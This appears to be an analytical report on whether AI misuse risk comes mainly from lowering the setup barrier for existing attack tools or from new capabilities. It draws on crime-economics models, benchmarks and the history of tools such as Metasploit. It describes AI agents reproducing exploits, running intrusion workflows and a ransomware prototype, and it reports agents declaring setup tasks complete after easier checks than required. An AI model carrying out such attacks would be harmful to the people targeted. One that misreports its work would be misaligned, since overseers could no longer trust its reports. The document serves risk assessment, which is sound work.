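# Lower setup barriers as a source of AI misuse risk, apart from gains in capability

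## The claim and the terms it uses

People who want to break into a computer seldom have to write their own software. Programs that attack known flaws are free and easy to find, partly because security researchers publish them so that others can test their own systems. Getting one to work is harder. It may stop at once because it needs a missing component, available only in an old version that conflicts with something else on the machine. Once that is fixed, the program may run but do nothing, because its author wrote it for a different release of the target's software, or it may fill the screen with text that could mean success or failure. A professional expects these problems and works through them, but many other people give up.

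AI systems can now do much of the setup work, which complicates the study of AI misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. An AI system might help people use existing methods that they could not get working. It might also do things that no available tool or expert could do. People often fail to distinguish these in public discussion, but it matters how much harm comes from each, because a test that detects one can easily miss the other. Most of the evidence concerns computer crime, where ready-made tools are plentiful, but the same question applies to fake sexual images, fraud and biological weapons.

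### Tools, people and AI systems

Red Hat, a software company, defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a system that lets an attacker compromise its security. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of such a flaw. An attack framework gathers many exploits and supporting tools behind one set of commands, so the user picks an exploit and fills in the details of the target. Metasploit is a well-known example, and Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* lists it among the basic security tools that both defenders and attackers use regularly.

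"Script kiddie" is an insulting name for an attacker who runs tools written by others without understanding them. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines the type as someone who can run existing attack software but cannot invent new exploits or build the tools to carry them out. The entry *script kiddies* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, adds that the tools are easy to operate, automated or "pre-configured", which means someone else has already done the hard part of getting them to run. Neither entry has a term for someone less skilled, who has the tool but cannot make it work.

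A chatbot answers questions and leaves its user to carry out any actions, while an agent runs tools itself and acts over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI risks, adds that an agent pursues its goals "with little to no human oversight". The difference comes partly from the harness, also called scaffolding, which is software outside the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

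Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of AI in the criminal underground, explain how a coding agent works. Developers train a model to include requests in its ordinary output, such as to read or write a file. The harness finds and carries out these requests, and the cycle repeats with the updated files. This makes a large difference to somebody stuck with a broken tool. A chatbot can explain an error message that the user pastes in, while an agent can read the message, change something and run the tool again, and the user need not know there was an error.

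Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers can measure it by giving one group an AI system and another group, say, only the internet. The participants are often novices, people without training in the relevant field. The measured uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group gets, since an AI system that beats a search engine may add little for someone who could already buy a working tool. Bengio and colleagues use the related term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could help cause serious harm, and developers usually run it before release.

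### What setup work consists of

Setup work means choosing, installing, tuning, connecting and repairing existing tools until they work on a given target. A harmless example is someone who inherits a box of German letters from the 1930s and wants to use free software to turn scans of them into English text.

Many programs recognise text in images, but some read old typefaces poorly, so choosing one takes some knowledge. Installing it requires a German language file and a particular version of an image library that the computer lacks. The program then needs tuning, because the standard settings suit clean modern print and turn the faint carbon copies into gibberish until the user raises the contrast. The translation program treats every line break as the end of a sentence, so somebody has to join up the lines of recognised text before it can be used as input. On page 40 everything stops with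 a message about memory, and somebody has to diagnose the real cause, which is a single scan saved at ten times the size of the rest. When the software finally reports that it has finished without errors, somebody still has to read the result and notice that page 12 is fluent English with little connection to the German.

The setup has many steps, and getting stuck on one can leave the user with nothing, even though none of them is difficult in the way that writing a text recogniser is. If a user has a four in five chance of completing each of the six parts, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of completing all six is only about one in four.

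Scientists have the same trouble with one another's programs. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that sets up the code published alongside security papers. The agent receives the paper, the code and any instructions, then runs commands and checks the output for missing components, mismatched versions and failed builds before trying again. It stops when the code runs or when it has no more fixes to suggest. If the code still doesn't run, a human expert gets a report of what went wrong, with much of the trial and error already done.

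Published exploits also need this kind of care. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) studies code that researchers release to show that a flaw is real. One report didn't name the platform needed to test the code, and another exploit failed on modern systems because of conflicting components. Language models helped to fill in missing details, interpret errors and adapt old code to new systems. This adaptation worked for three exploits that the researchers had previously failed to reproduce. Flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, usually take long rounds of debugging, but one took 1.5 person-hours with a model's help.

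Other researchers have handed whole stages to agents. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) divides the work among a planning agent that works out what the software needs, an agent that sets it up, and a critic that reads the logs so that the system can correct its mistakes. (CVE is the public catalogue of known flaws.) Without the planning agent, models consistently overlooked prerequisites and the setup failed. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) is a set of test tasks built from old bugs, each of which needs a specific version of the source code, particular build settings and often outdated build tools. The researchers judged that recreating hundreds of such environments by hand was infeasible, so they used coding agents in a harness with access to files, commands and build tools.

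Agents were still weak at tuning in 2025. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) compared 20 agents and tried the best three on 80 real flaws in web software. These three handled flaws in simple libraries well but consistently failed where several components and a login had to work together. They could also run exploit code without triggering the intended flaw. Later agents may well do better, but reproducing a flaw in a laboratory will still differ from attacking somebody else's system. Researchers can rebuild and restart the vulnerable machine as often as they like. An intruder does not have to build the target but usually cannot look inside it.

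### "Barrier to entry" and "configuration barrier"

The configuration barrier is the time, money and knowledge a person needs to set up a tool that already exists. It can fall without anything new becoming possible. A capability gain, by contrast, is an AI system's new ability to reach an outcome that skilled people with existing tools could not reach, or could reach only rarely.

"Configuration barrier" is not an established term. Most sources use the phrase "barrier to entry", and use it for several things at once. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 experts on scams, child safety, extremism and other online harms. Participants agreed that AI had lowered the barrier to entry, and they drew comparisons with older tools. Specialised software kits had earlier let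 more people run scams, and faking a photograph used to take Photoshop, expertise and time. This is close to a configuration barrier, since the outcome was already possible but took more effort.

The internet company Cloudflare uses the same phrase more loosely. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Supercharge Sophisticated Cyber-Attacks, Says Cloudflare*, the company's example is an actor who could not write a convincing phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords) or custom malware, but can now have a language model produce both. The model is writing something new rather than repairing an existing tool, although a skilled person could have written it too. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers* (2026) goes further, describing a lower "expertise barrier" where AI has carried out parts of real intrusions by itself. A lower barrier to entry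 may therefore refer to an easier tool, a newly written one, or an AI system that takes over the attack, and only the first is plainly a matter of setup.

### The four premises

The claim that lower setup barriers are the main source of AI misuse risk rests on four premises:

1. Most AI-assisted harm uses methods that already worked and that somebody had already automated.
2. Setup work held back many people who wanted to use those methods.
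3. AI removes much of that work.
4. The added people and attempts cause more harm than AI's new abilities do.

These need separate evidence, because support for one does not establish the whole claim. On known methods, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI had so far mainly accelerated or scaled existing kinds of cyberattack rather than created new ones. Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* likewise notes that AI-generated attacks often exploit known vulnerabilities, which takes less precision than exploiting unknown ones. But "accelerated or scaled" also covers skilled attackers who work faster and never faced much of a configuration barrier, so old methods could dominate even if no new people were using them.

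It is harder to observe whether setup work held people back, since those who gave up leave little trace, but there are indirect signs. Hughes and colleagues describe how sellers of hard-to-use crime tools came to offer buyers help to "configure and operate these tools", and how this help grew into a market of its own. That suggests setup was a real obstacle. It also means that people with money and the right contacts could already get around it, so the premise has to be about people who lacked money or contacts, or who would not have gone to the trouble. Outside computing, Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has. Capability there is much broader than setup work and includes planning and carrying out an attack.

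AI removes setup work only if it does more than give useful advice. A novice who must still know which tool to ask for, or notice when an agent has failed while reporting success, still faces a barrier, though a lower one. The help must also be obtainable despite the safeguards developers put on their models, and it must be better than existing tutorials, forums and paid services.

The argument depends most on the comparison in premise 4. Someone could accept the other three premises and still hold that a few attacks of a new kind outweigh thousands of the old kind. More attempts also may not cause much more damage. The Jargon File noted before generative AI that script-kiddie tools usually do minimal harm because security people know most of them well. But Schneier recalls in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that the number of potential attackers rose once such tools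 became widespread, and AI is now widening the gap between skill and ability.

The claim is open to two objections. The first is that new capability is the larger danger. Supporters of this view can point to findings by the security company Check Point, reported by Campus Technology, that AI ran exploitation workflows in real intrusions and generated thousands of commands with minimal human direction. The second is that AI has so far changed little in practice. Drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled actors got little out of AI coding tools compared with the pre-made scripts they already had.

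## Setup cost and capability as separate quantities

Setup takes time and money before an attack earns anything, and the amount doesn't depend on how well the attack then goes. Capability matters afterwards, because it affects how often the attack works and which targets it can reach. In theory, either can change without the other. Researchers who study the economics of computer crime have built models that help show the effect of each change, although the main ones predate concerns about language models.

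### Why most possible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley (2011) observed in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that most people ignore most of the security advice they get. People reuse passwords, put off updates and click through warnings, so a determined attacker could get at almost any of them. Yet estimates available at the time suggested that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a given year, and the paper tries to explain why the figure was so low.

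Their explanation is that attackers have to make a living. Someone who attacks a million strangers pays for every attempt but earns only from those that succeed, so the attack has to pay on average across the whole crowd. It isn't enough that some people in the crowd would be easy and profitable victims, because the attacker doesn't know which ones they are. Florêncio and Herley give a formula for the expected profit, which in simplified notation is:

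profit = (1 − s) × (sum of pᵢ × gᵢ over all users attacked) − C(N)

Here pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and C(N) is the cost of reaching N users. This cost often barely depends on N. An attacker might be able to send spam to 350 million people for $100, but could not reach 3.5 million for $1.

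Their best-known example is a person who uses their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. An acquaintance could exploit the password in a minute, but attacking such passwords at scale doesn't earn enough to sustain a business.

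In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley treats an attack as profitable when its average gain, counting failures as well as successes, exceeds its cost. That cost includes finding victims and turning access into money, which is often the hardest part. Herley argues that automated attacks have meaningful costs too. Even when a script finds victims cheaply, somebody had to set it up and provide the infrastructure, and a script that finds dozens of victims today may not find dozens more tomorrow. Herley concludes that cost is the main limit on attackers.

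Attackers who must spend effort on each victim also need a way to identify good targets. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attempt in 20 must pay off, the attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among good targets than among everybody else. Such signs are rare, and Herley argued in an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that this is why most users never experience most kinds of attack.

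All of this assumes that attackers want money. Florêncio and Herley exclude revenge, curiosity, fame, and well-funded groups pursuing a particular target. That is a serious omission here, because someone who wants to humiliate an ex-partner will accept a loss that no criminal business would. Setup still takes that person time and patience, but they give up when they lose interest, and nobody can calculate that point from prices.

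### Attackers who avoid work

Florêncio and Herley's argument explains which attacks happen at all. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, asked how often people who already attack at scale add a new exploit. Earlier research had found mass attacks on only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases, although standard security advice assumes that attackers will eventually use every flaw they can.

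In the model, adding an exploit has a large fixed cost. Keeping it running costs very little, since attackers can automate chores such as disguising the code from antivirus software. Income falls slowly as owners update their machines. An attacker in this position does best by doing nothing for a long time, then paying for a new exploit when the old one no longer earns enough. Allodi and colleagues derive the best waiting time T for the next exploit:

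T = (1/δ) × log[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δ × N ]

C is the fixed cost of the new exploit, r is the income from each compromised machine, and N is the number of machines in the population. Δ is the extra share of those machines that the new exploit would compromise, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ measures how much the attacker prefers money now to money later. A higher C makes the attacker wait longer, while a higher Δ shortens the wait because income from the additional victims helps cover C. If the new exploit works only on machines that the old one already reaches, Δ is zero and the attacker has little reason to develop it.

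When C falls to zero, the formula describes the tireless attacker of security textbooks. An AI system that made new exploits almost effortless to add would make ordinary attackers behave more like this one. They would switch among more flaws, so defenders could no longer rely on blocking the few that everyone uses.

To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used about two million attack signatures, the traces left when Symantec's security software detects an attack. The data, extracted in July 2013, covered more than a million computers, some for as long as three years. The researchers sorted pairs of attacks on similar machines into three types: those that used the same flaw twice, those that used different flaws in different versions of a program, and those that used different flaws in the same version. A work-averse attacker should produce many pairs of the first type, fewer of the second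 and hardly any of the third.

Repeated use of the same flaw was the most common pattern in every category of software. A second attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after around 800 days, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still relied on the same exploit. The rest of the predicted order held for browser plug-ins, but the results for server software were mixed, and the researchers saw no new flaws in office software.

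Internet Explorer was an exception to the pattern, since attackers used two different flaws in the same version. The researchers found from the published code that the second exploit was essentially the first one rearranged, with different variable names. It had taken almost no work to make, so the attackers had no reason not to use it. This is only one pair of flaws, but it is the closest thing in the data to a test of what happens when the fixed effort of developing an exploit disappears.

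The regression accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. The data is also old and doesn't identify individual attackers. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the same pattern could also arise if only a handful of people can write working exploits and they are short of time rather than unwilling to do the work, or if attackers struggle to find suppliers for all the parts they need. The researchers doubt the first explanation because underground markets have many competing sellers.

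If attackers avoid work, AI that makes exploits easier to adopt will lead them to use more exploits. If exploit writers are the bottleneck, easier adoption will change little, but AI that can write exploits will change a lot. The model alone can't show which explanation is right, because its fixed cost includes both writing an exploit and getting one to work. It also leaves out new people becoming attackers, because everyone in it is already one.

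### A worked example

A simpler model can cover people who have not yet started. Suppose that someone considers attacking n targets. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and then brings in g dollars. Each attempt costs c dollars to run, and F is the cost of setting everything up. Then:

profit = n(pg − c) − F

Suppose an attacker can use a tool on 100 targets (all numbers here are invented). Each attempt costs $2 to run and has a 2% chance of earning $500, so the average profit is $8 per attempt, or $800 in total before setup costs. An expert who can get the tool working for $100 makes $700. A novice would need weeks of frustration and some paid help, worth $1,200 in all, and stays out because they would lose $400.

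An AI system could cut the novice's setup cost to $100, or it could leave setup costs unchanged and raise everyone's success rate to 6%.

| | Before | Setup costs the novice $100 | Success rate rises to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | stays out (would lose $400) | makes $700 | makes $1,600 |
| Expert | makes $700 | makes $700 | makes $2,700 |
| Expert's lead | $700 | $0 | $1,100 |

The novice becomes an attacker either way, so counting new attackers would not show whether setup cost fell or the success rate rose, but comparing the novice with the expert would. A lower setup cost closes the gap between them, because the expert had hardly any setup cost left to save. A higher success rate helps the expert too, and in this example the expert's lead grows.

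Small changes in setup cost or success rate may have no effect on the novice. At a 2% success rate, the novice breaks even when setup costs $800, so a fall from $1,200 to $900 isn't enough to bring the novice in. If setup stays at $1,200, the success rate has to reach 2.8% for the novice to break even. At 2.7%, the expert's profit rises from $700 to $1,050 while the novice stays out. How much harm cheaper setup causes therefore depends on how many people are just short of breaking even, and I know of no good way to count them.

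This diagnostic can mislead. Experts who already succeed nearly every time have little room to improve, so even a large gain in capability would show up mainly among novices and look like a lower setup barrier. Experts may also benefit from easier setup, particularly when they move to an unfamiliar kind of target. Researchers who recruit only novices can't apply the diagnostic.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of nearly the same form, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing an exploit. The paper focuses mostly on the first two terms. Criminals usually treat all their victims alike because tailoring an attack to each one takes too much labour, but a language model can read a victim's files and look for whatever is worth most. In a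 test on half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a model found more than 600 passwords, with over 95% of its hits correct, while conventional software found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct. The conventional software cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest models cost roughly $60 to $100. So AI can also raise g, and at first it may do so by raising c.

Published costs for AI attacks are mostly running costs. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype of software that locks a victim's files for ransom, using a language model to compose the attack as it runs. One complete run cost about $0.70 in model fees. That figure measures c and excludes F, the skilled labour the researchers had already put into designing the prototype and getting it working. A novice without their code would still need that labour.

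The example also assumes, too simply, that each new attacker adds as much harm as the last. Florêncio and Herley's hundred attackers all got into the same accounts. Lohn (2026) argues in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that when many copies of the same attack hit one target, they usually all fail or all succeed, because a defence that stops one copy stops the rest. A thousand novices running the same tool may be little worse than one for a company with well-maintained defences.

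Lohn then asks what would happen if AI made every attempt different. Let q be the chance that an attempt gets past any one defence, k the number of defences, and N the number of independent attempts. The chance of at least one break-in is:

L = 1 − (1 − qᵏ)ᴺ

In Lohn's example, an attacker makes five attempts against ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, giving a break-in chance of about 0.1%. If better attacks raise each defence's failure rate to 60%, the chance of a break-in rises to about 3%. Reaching 3% with attacks of the old quality would take about 140 attempts. With only one defence and one attempt, adding a second independent attempt of the old quality has a larger effect than improving the attack. The second attempt raises the chance of a break-in from 43% to about 68%, while the better attack raises it to 60%.

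The effect of having more attackers therefore depends on the victim. Against households and neglected websites with one weak layer of protection, more attackers can do as much damage as better ones, provided they don't all try the same thing. Against a bank with many layers, attackers' skill matters much more than their number. Defenders can also respond by adding layers. By the same formula, the organisation with ten defences could face five million independent attempts and keep its risk at 0.1% if it had 27 defences of the same quality. That would be hard to achieve, since real defences often share weaknesses and all of them get in the way of people trying to work.

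### Three tests

Real cases seldom come with values for p and F. Three questions can help to class them anyway:

- The expert test: could an expert with older tools have done it?
- The tool test: did a working tool already exist?
- The interface test: does the effect remain when the model is held fixed and only the interface changes?

If the answer to all three is yes, AI has lowered the configuration barrier. If an expert could not have done the task and no tool for it existed, the case looks like a capability gain. Many cases fall in between.

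The expert test is useful only if it specifies a budget and a scale, because experts with ten years and a large staff could do almost anything that AI can do. An expert could have read one Enron employee's email and found something to use for blackmail, but no criminal group could have paid people to do the same for a million victims. The result of the test therefore depends on how many victims it specifies.

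In the tool test, "working" is hard to define. There may be a program that does the job on the actual target, a program that does it on last year's version, or just a written description of the method. Only the first clearly counts as an existing tool. For the second, the answer depends on how much somebody had to change. The count of known techniques by Verizon, the telecoms company, is useful evidence of whether methods are old, but a known technique may still lack a working tool. In the Internet Explorer case, the attackers technically did have a new exploit, although renaming variables is closer to setup than to invention.

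Experiments on harnesses provide some evidence for use in the interface test. *Incalmo* (2025) reports trials in which language models had to break into practice networks made up of several computers. Leading models using existing methods largely failed. They chose irrelevant tasks, ran incorrect commands and lost track of what they had found. The researchers then built a system in which the model makes only the broad plan and passes each task to a specialised agent that handles the details. This system mattered more than the model's size, and even smaller models using it succeeded in most of the networks. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees.

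By the interface test, most of that improvement did not come from a better model. But calling it only an interface change would understate the work, because the researchers put a lot of expert knowledge into the specialised agents. Their work was more like writing an easy-to-use attack tool in which the language model chooses which action to take. The combined system could do something that the model could not do before, but this is not a capability gain in the sense used here, because skilled people could already break into networks of this kind.

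The test is also harder to run than it sounds, because developers now train models to work inside a harness, and an older model may do nothing useful in a new one. In that case the model and the interface have improved together, and there may be no fair way to judge how much each contributed.

### The objection that setup is itself a capability

There is good reason to doubt that any of these tests can separate the channels. Installing, configuring and debugging software are themselves capabilities, so when AI lowers the configuration barrier, it does so by becoming more capable. On this view, "setup got easier" and "the model got better" describe the same event, and it makes no sense to ask which one caused the harm.

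*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 tasks that involved getting published research software to run. Each agent received a paper, its code and a bare Linux machine, and had to get a chosen experiment from the paper running. A hidden program then ran that experiment to check the result. All five models used the same harness, tools and instructions. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 51.0% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 47.1%, Gemini-3.1-Pro on 27.5%, Grok-4.20 on 11.8% and GPT-5.4-Mini on 7.8%. Only the model differed, so it must account for most of the spread.

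The failures support the same conclusion. In 102 of the 181 failed attempts, the agent ended the attempt itself, often after running an easier check than the task required. Wang and colleagues describe this as a problem of judging when the work is complete. A novice is unlikely to catch the mistake, so the novice's setup cost depends directly on how good the model is. Stronger models have come out since.

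The harness also affects how well an agent sets up software. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a memory of 667 lessons from earlier setup attempts, each recording a problem, its cause and the command that fixed it. The agent looks through a new project, guesses what might go wrong and retrieves the relevant lessons before it starts. Using openly available models, it set up 75% of 112 projects in nine programming languages, and the success rate fell when Chen and colleagues removed either the memory or the method of searching it. A year earlier, the best method in *EnvBench* (2025) had configured 6.69% of Python projects and 29.47% of projects in Java and related languages. The benchmarks differ too much to compare these figures directly. Still, AI systems clearly vary in their ability to set up software, and developers can improve that ability by changing the model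 or the harness.

The skills needed to repair an existing exploit and to write a new one also overlap, with no obvious boundary between them. An agent that finds a missing library is doing setup. But to work out why an exploit for one version of a program fails on the next, it has to understand the flaw, and that understanding would take it a good part of the way to writing the exploit from scratch.

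Someone could make the same objection in terms of cost. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) argues that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. It proposes tracking a "basket of cyber goods", much as economists track grocery prices, to see how AI changes the cost of typical attacks. The basket includes finding unknown flaws, which can take months of expert work. If AI finds one in an afternoon, the cost of that stage has fallen, and the profit formula counts this as a fall in F, exactly as it does cheaper installation. The paper even uses "capability uplift" to mean that more people can launch sophisticated attacks, which this report calls a lower skill floor.

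I think the objection is right that the same skills can both lower setup barriers and produce new kinds of attack, but it goes too far in treating the outcomes as the same. A model that gets an old exploit running for a novice is using a real and perhaps recently acquired ability, but the attack is new only to the novice. Experts could already carry it out, and defenders may already know how to stop it. If a model breaks something that skilled people had tried and failed to break, the attack is new to everyone and nobody has a defence ready.

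The reply fails when an agent does the whole job. Suppose a novice types in a goal, and the agent chooses the tools, sets them up, selects the targets and carries out the attack. The agent hasn't helped the novice over the configuration barrier in any ordinary sense, because the novice never uses the tools. If the agent performs about as well as a human expert, the novice's profit rises from nothing to $700 and the expert's stays at $700. A lower setup cost would produce the same figures, but here the agent's capability alone produced them, so using the diagnostic would lead to the wrong conclusion about the cause. If the agent performs better than the expert, and both the novice and the expert use it, each makes $2,700. The two signs then appear together, because the gap closes and the expert also gains.

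When an agent merely matches an expert, the outcome is still "new only to the actor", but a developer can't choose safeguards from that description without also knowing where the ability is. In this case the ability is in the agent, so removing an easy installer or a friendly interface would achieve nothing. Asking whether the outcome is new is more useful for predicting what attacks to expect.

A weakness of the "new to the world" criterion is that its results change over time. Once a model is on sale, it becomes one of the existing tools, and the next model has to be compared with what people can already do with it. The same help can count as a capability gain in March and as ordinary setup help by December, so a classification is of little use without a date.

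### Three cases

A ready-made installer is the easiest case. Someone takes an attack tool that needs a dozen awkward setup steps and packages it to install with one click. The tool already worked and an expert could already use it, so the installer lowers only the configuration barrier. Although there is no AI model to hold fixed, the interface test gives the same result as the other tests because only the packaging has changed.

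Suppose a developer adds a chat window to a model that programmers could already reach through code. The model itself does not change. Anything people can newly do with it comes from the interface, and experts could already have done it with a few lines of code. By all three tests this is a fall in the configuration barrier, but the barrier is to the model rather than to an attack tool. The model may have been a capability gain when it first appeared, with the effect delayed until ordinary people could use it. Anyone who counted misuse before and after the chat window opened would see a jump and might well attribute it to a more capable model. If the developer also improved the model on the same day without announcing it, observers could make the reverse mistake and attribute the better model's effects to the interface, because the interface test works only if the model stays the same.

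Finding an unknown flaw is a less clear capability gain under the expert test than it first appears. No public tool for that flaw can have existed, but skilled people find unknown flaws all the time. Carlini and colleagues were particularly interested in simple flaws in software with only a few thousand users, which experts could find easily but seldom look for because there is too little money in it. An agent that finds thousands of these flaws is doing easy work that nobody had bothered to do, though in a quantity no expert could match. The case for a capability gain is about as strong as it can be when the agent finds a flaw in heavily used software that many capable people have already searched. Applying the interface test would also mean checking whether the same model could have found the flaw in a plain chat, or only in a harness that let it run the software and try things.

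The classification can change again after the discovery. If somebody publishes a working exploit for the flaw, it becomes another free tool that many people have but cannot get to run. Owners of affected systems start installing the patch, if there is one. The agent's next user may be a novice who wants help with a missing library, and by then an expert could carry out the whole attack without any AI.

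## Attack tools for people without skill before generative AI

Free attack software was common long before language models, but while many people could download it, few could run it. From the mid-1990s on, programmers repackaged it for less knowledgeable users, and each package moved some of the setup work from the user to the programmer. Several of these packages caused public alarm about large numbers of unskilled attackers. The alarm is easy to document, but hardly anybody counted attacks before and after a tool came out.

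### From scanners to worm kits

SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), released in April 1995, checked the services running on a network's computers for possible weaknesses. It automated the search for known problems but left any break-in to the user. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, noted in its advisory that SATAN also pointed users to patches and workarounds. *Was it… SATAN?*, published in ACM DTRAP, describes the tool as "clearly the good guy" for system administrators, while news reports warned that it might bring down the internet.

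Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995) made fun of the warnings in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, a message to two security mailing lists. Klaus argued that awkward installation would keep unskilled people from using the tool. SATAN needed 32 megabytes of memory and had crashed a machine with 16, and users first had to install other software, including the programming language Perl. Most hackers, Klaus wrote, "aren't able to run anything unless it's a no brainer script". But two days was far too soon to judge. Klaus had no figures on break-ins and suggested asking CERT. The message also advertised Klaus's own scanner, which needed no extra packages.

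Remote-control programs made it easier to control a computer after breaking into it. Back Orifice, which the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow released in 1998, let people operate someone else's Windows computer from a graphical panel. People feared that anyone could now spy on anyone. Users no longer needed to know much about Windows, but they still had to get the program onto the victim's machine, often by disguising it as something harmless. There are no reliable counts of the intrusions that followed.

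In February 2000, denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until real visitors can't get through, took Yahoo offline for about three hours. They hit eBay, CNN and Amazon two days later, according to Stanford University's *Social Implications of Computer Viruses*, a student project. The suspect was a Canadian teenager. The attack software let one person direct many hijacked computers, at least 50 in Yahoo's case, though somebody still had to hijack them first. Dion (2001), in *Script Kiddies and Packet Monkeys*, quotes a hacker who called this "old, tired technology being run in a big way". Dion also describes websites that supplied attack programs with step-by-step instructions, and lists of vulnerable servers that people traded, which let attackers skip scanning for targets.

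In 2001, a 20-year-old Dutch man released an email worm disguised as a photograph of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. He said he could not program and had made the worm by pointing and clicking in a worm-making kit. Hundreds of thousands of copies were circulating within three days, although the worm did little besides spread. Such kits had existed since 1990 but had become much easier to use.

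The worm kit's user had almost nothing to adjust, because recipients ran the attachment themselves, on computers that mostly had the same software. Flooding a website with traffic also requires little adjustment, since it works against most sites whatever software they run. Hamlyn-Harris, in *Hackers' kit bag*, describes a later flooding tool whose user only had to enter an address and click a button. In some versions, one person chose the target for thousands of participants. Members of the activist group Anonymous used the tool against businesses and governments.

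The CERT Coordination Center's *Overview of Attack Trends*, published in 2002, divides automated attacks into four phases:

- scanning for victims
- breaking into vulnerable systems
- spreading to further systems
- managing the attack tools already in place

Attackers used to finish a wide scan before they exploited anything, but newer tools did both at once. Before 2000, a person had to start each new round of attack. The worms Code Red and Nimda started new rounds by themselves and spread across the world in less than 18 hours. Code Red infected more than 250,000 systems in nine hours on 19 July 2001. Early tools followed one fixed sequence, while those of 2002 could vary their behaviour at random, follow predefined decision paths, or take instructions from the intruder.

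CERT's figures show how far automation could spread a single attack, but they aren't evidence that more people had become attackers, because a worm written by one person can reach a quarter of a million machines on its own.

### Metasploit and its first users

The attack framework Metasploit appeared in late 2003. It let users combine any of its exploits with a payload, the code that runs after an exploit succeeds. They no longer had to hunt for exploits of doubtful quality or write the connecting code. *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013) reports that newly public exploits typically became Metasploit modules extremely quickly, sometimes within hours. In 2011, the security researcher Josh Corman summed up the worry as "HD Moore's Law", named after Metasploit's creator: "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit".

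Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, tried to find out who was using Metasploit. They had nearly four years of records from honeypots, decoy computers set up to be attacked, at about 50 sites in 30 countries. They ran Metasploit's exploits against their own decoy, recorded the traffic, and searched the records for the same patterns. The search found about 19,000 groups of matching traces, many of which plainly had nothing to do with Metasploit. They then kept only the 700 groups that were unusually active around the day the relevant module came out.

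Activity in these groups peaked one day after an exploit's release and had mostly ended a day or two later. Some attacks came shortly before the official release. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected script kiddies to produce a slower rise and fall as word spread. They concluded that a limited number of well-organised people were trying each new exploit immediately, using it systematically and then moving on.

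The researchers' filter was responsible for part of this result. It discarded any group whose busiest day fell more than five days from the release, so it would have removed a slow build-up among less skilled users. The researchers later relaxed some of the conditions as a check. The honeypots were also more likely to catch people who attacked large numbers of addresses, which was hard to do from Metasploit's graphical interface and easy from its command line. A beginner using the menus to attack one acquaintance would probably never have connected to a honeypot. The study is good evidence that skilled people adopted Metasploit quickly, but weaker evidence about whether unskilled people did.

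### Eight successes in 1,223 attempts

Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, tested the common claim that attackers need only follow instructions and push buttons. They used a cyber range, a closed network built for security experiments, with 204 vulnerable machines. An automated scanner listed each machine's weaknesses, and the researchers chose ready-made exploits to match. Each exploit followed a planned series of steps, so that an attempt would not fail merely because, for example, the target was switched off.

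Holm and Sommestad made 1,223 attempts, and eight succeeded, or about one in 150. At most eight of the 204 machines were therefore compromised. All eight successes came from one module, which attacks a flaw in old versions of Windows. The other 44 modules never worked. They concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who can't tune them.

A follow-up at the same range, Holm and Rodhe's *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation*, helps to explain the result. Holm and Rodhe configured exploits the way popular automatic attack tools do, filling in the obvious settings, such as the target's address, and leaving the rest at their defaults. One module had 52 settings, most of which require deep knowledge of both the exploit and the program under attack. Many modules must also be set for the exact version of the target. The successful Windows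 module had 73 variants, some differing only in the language of the installation, and an exploit usually fails if the user picks the wrong one. Holm and Rodhe used automatic selection where a module offered it and otherwise tried every variant.

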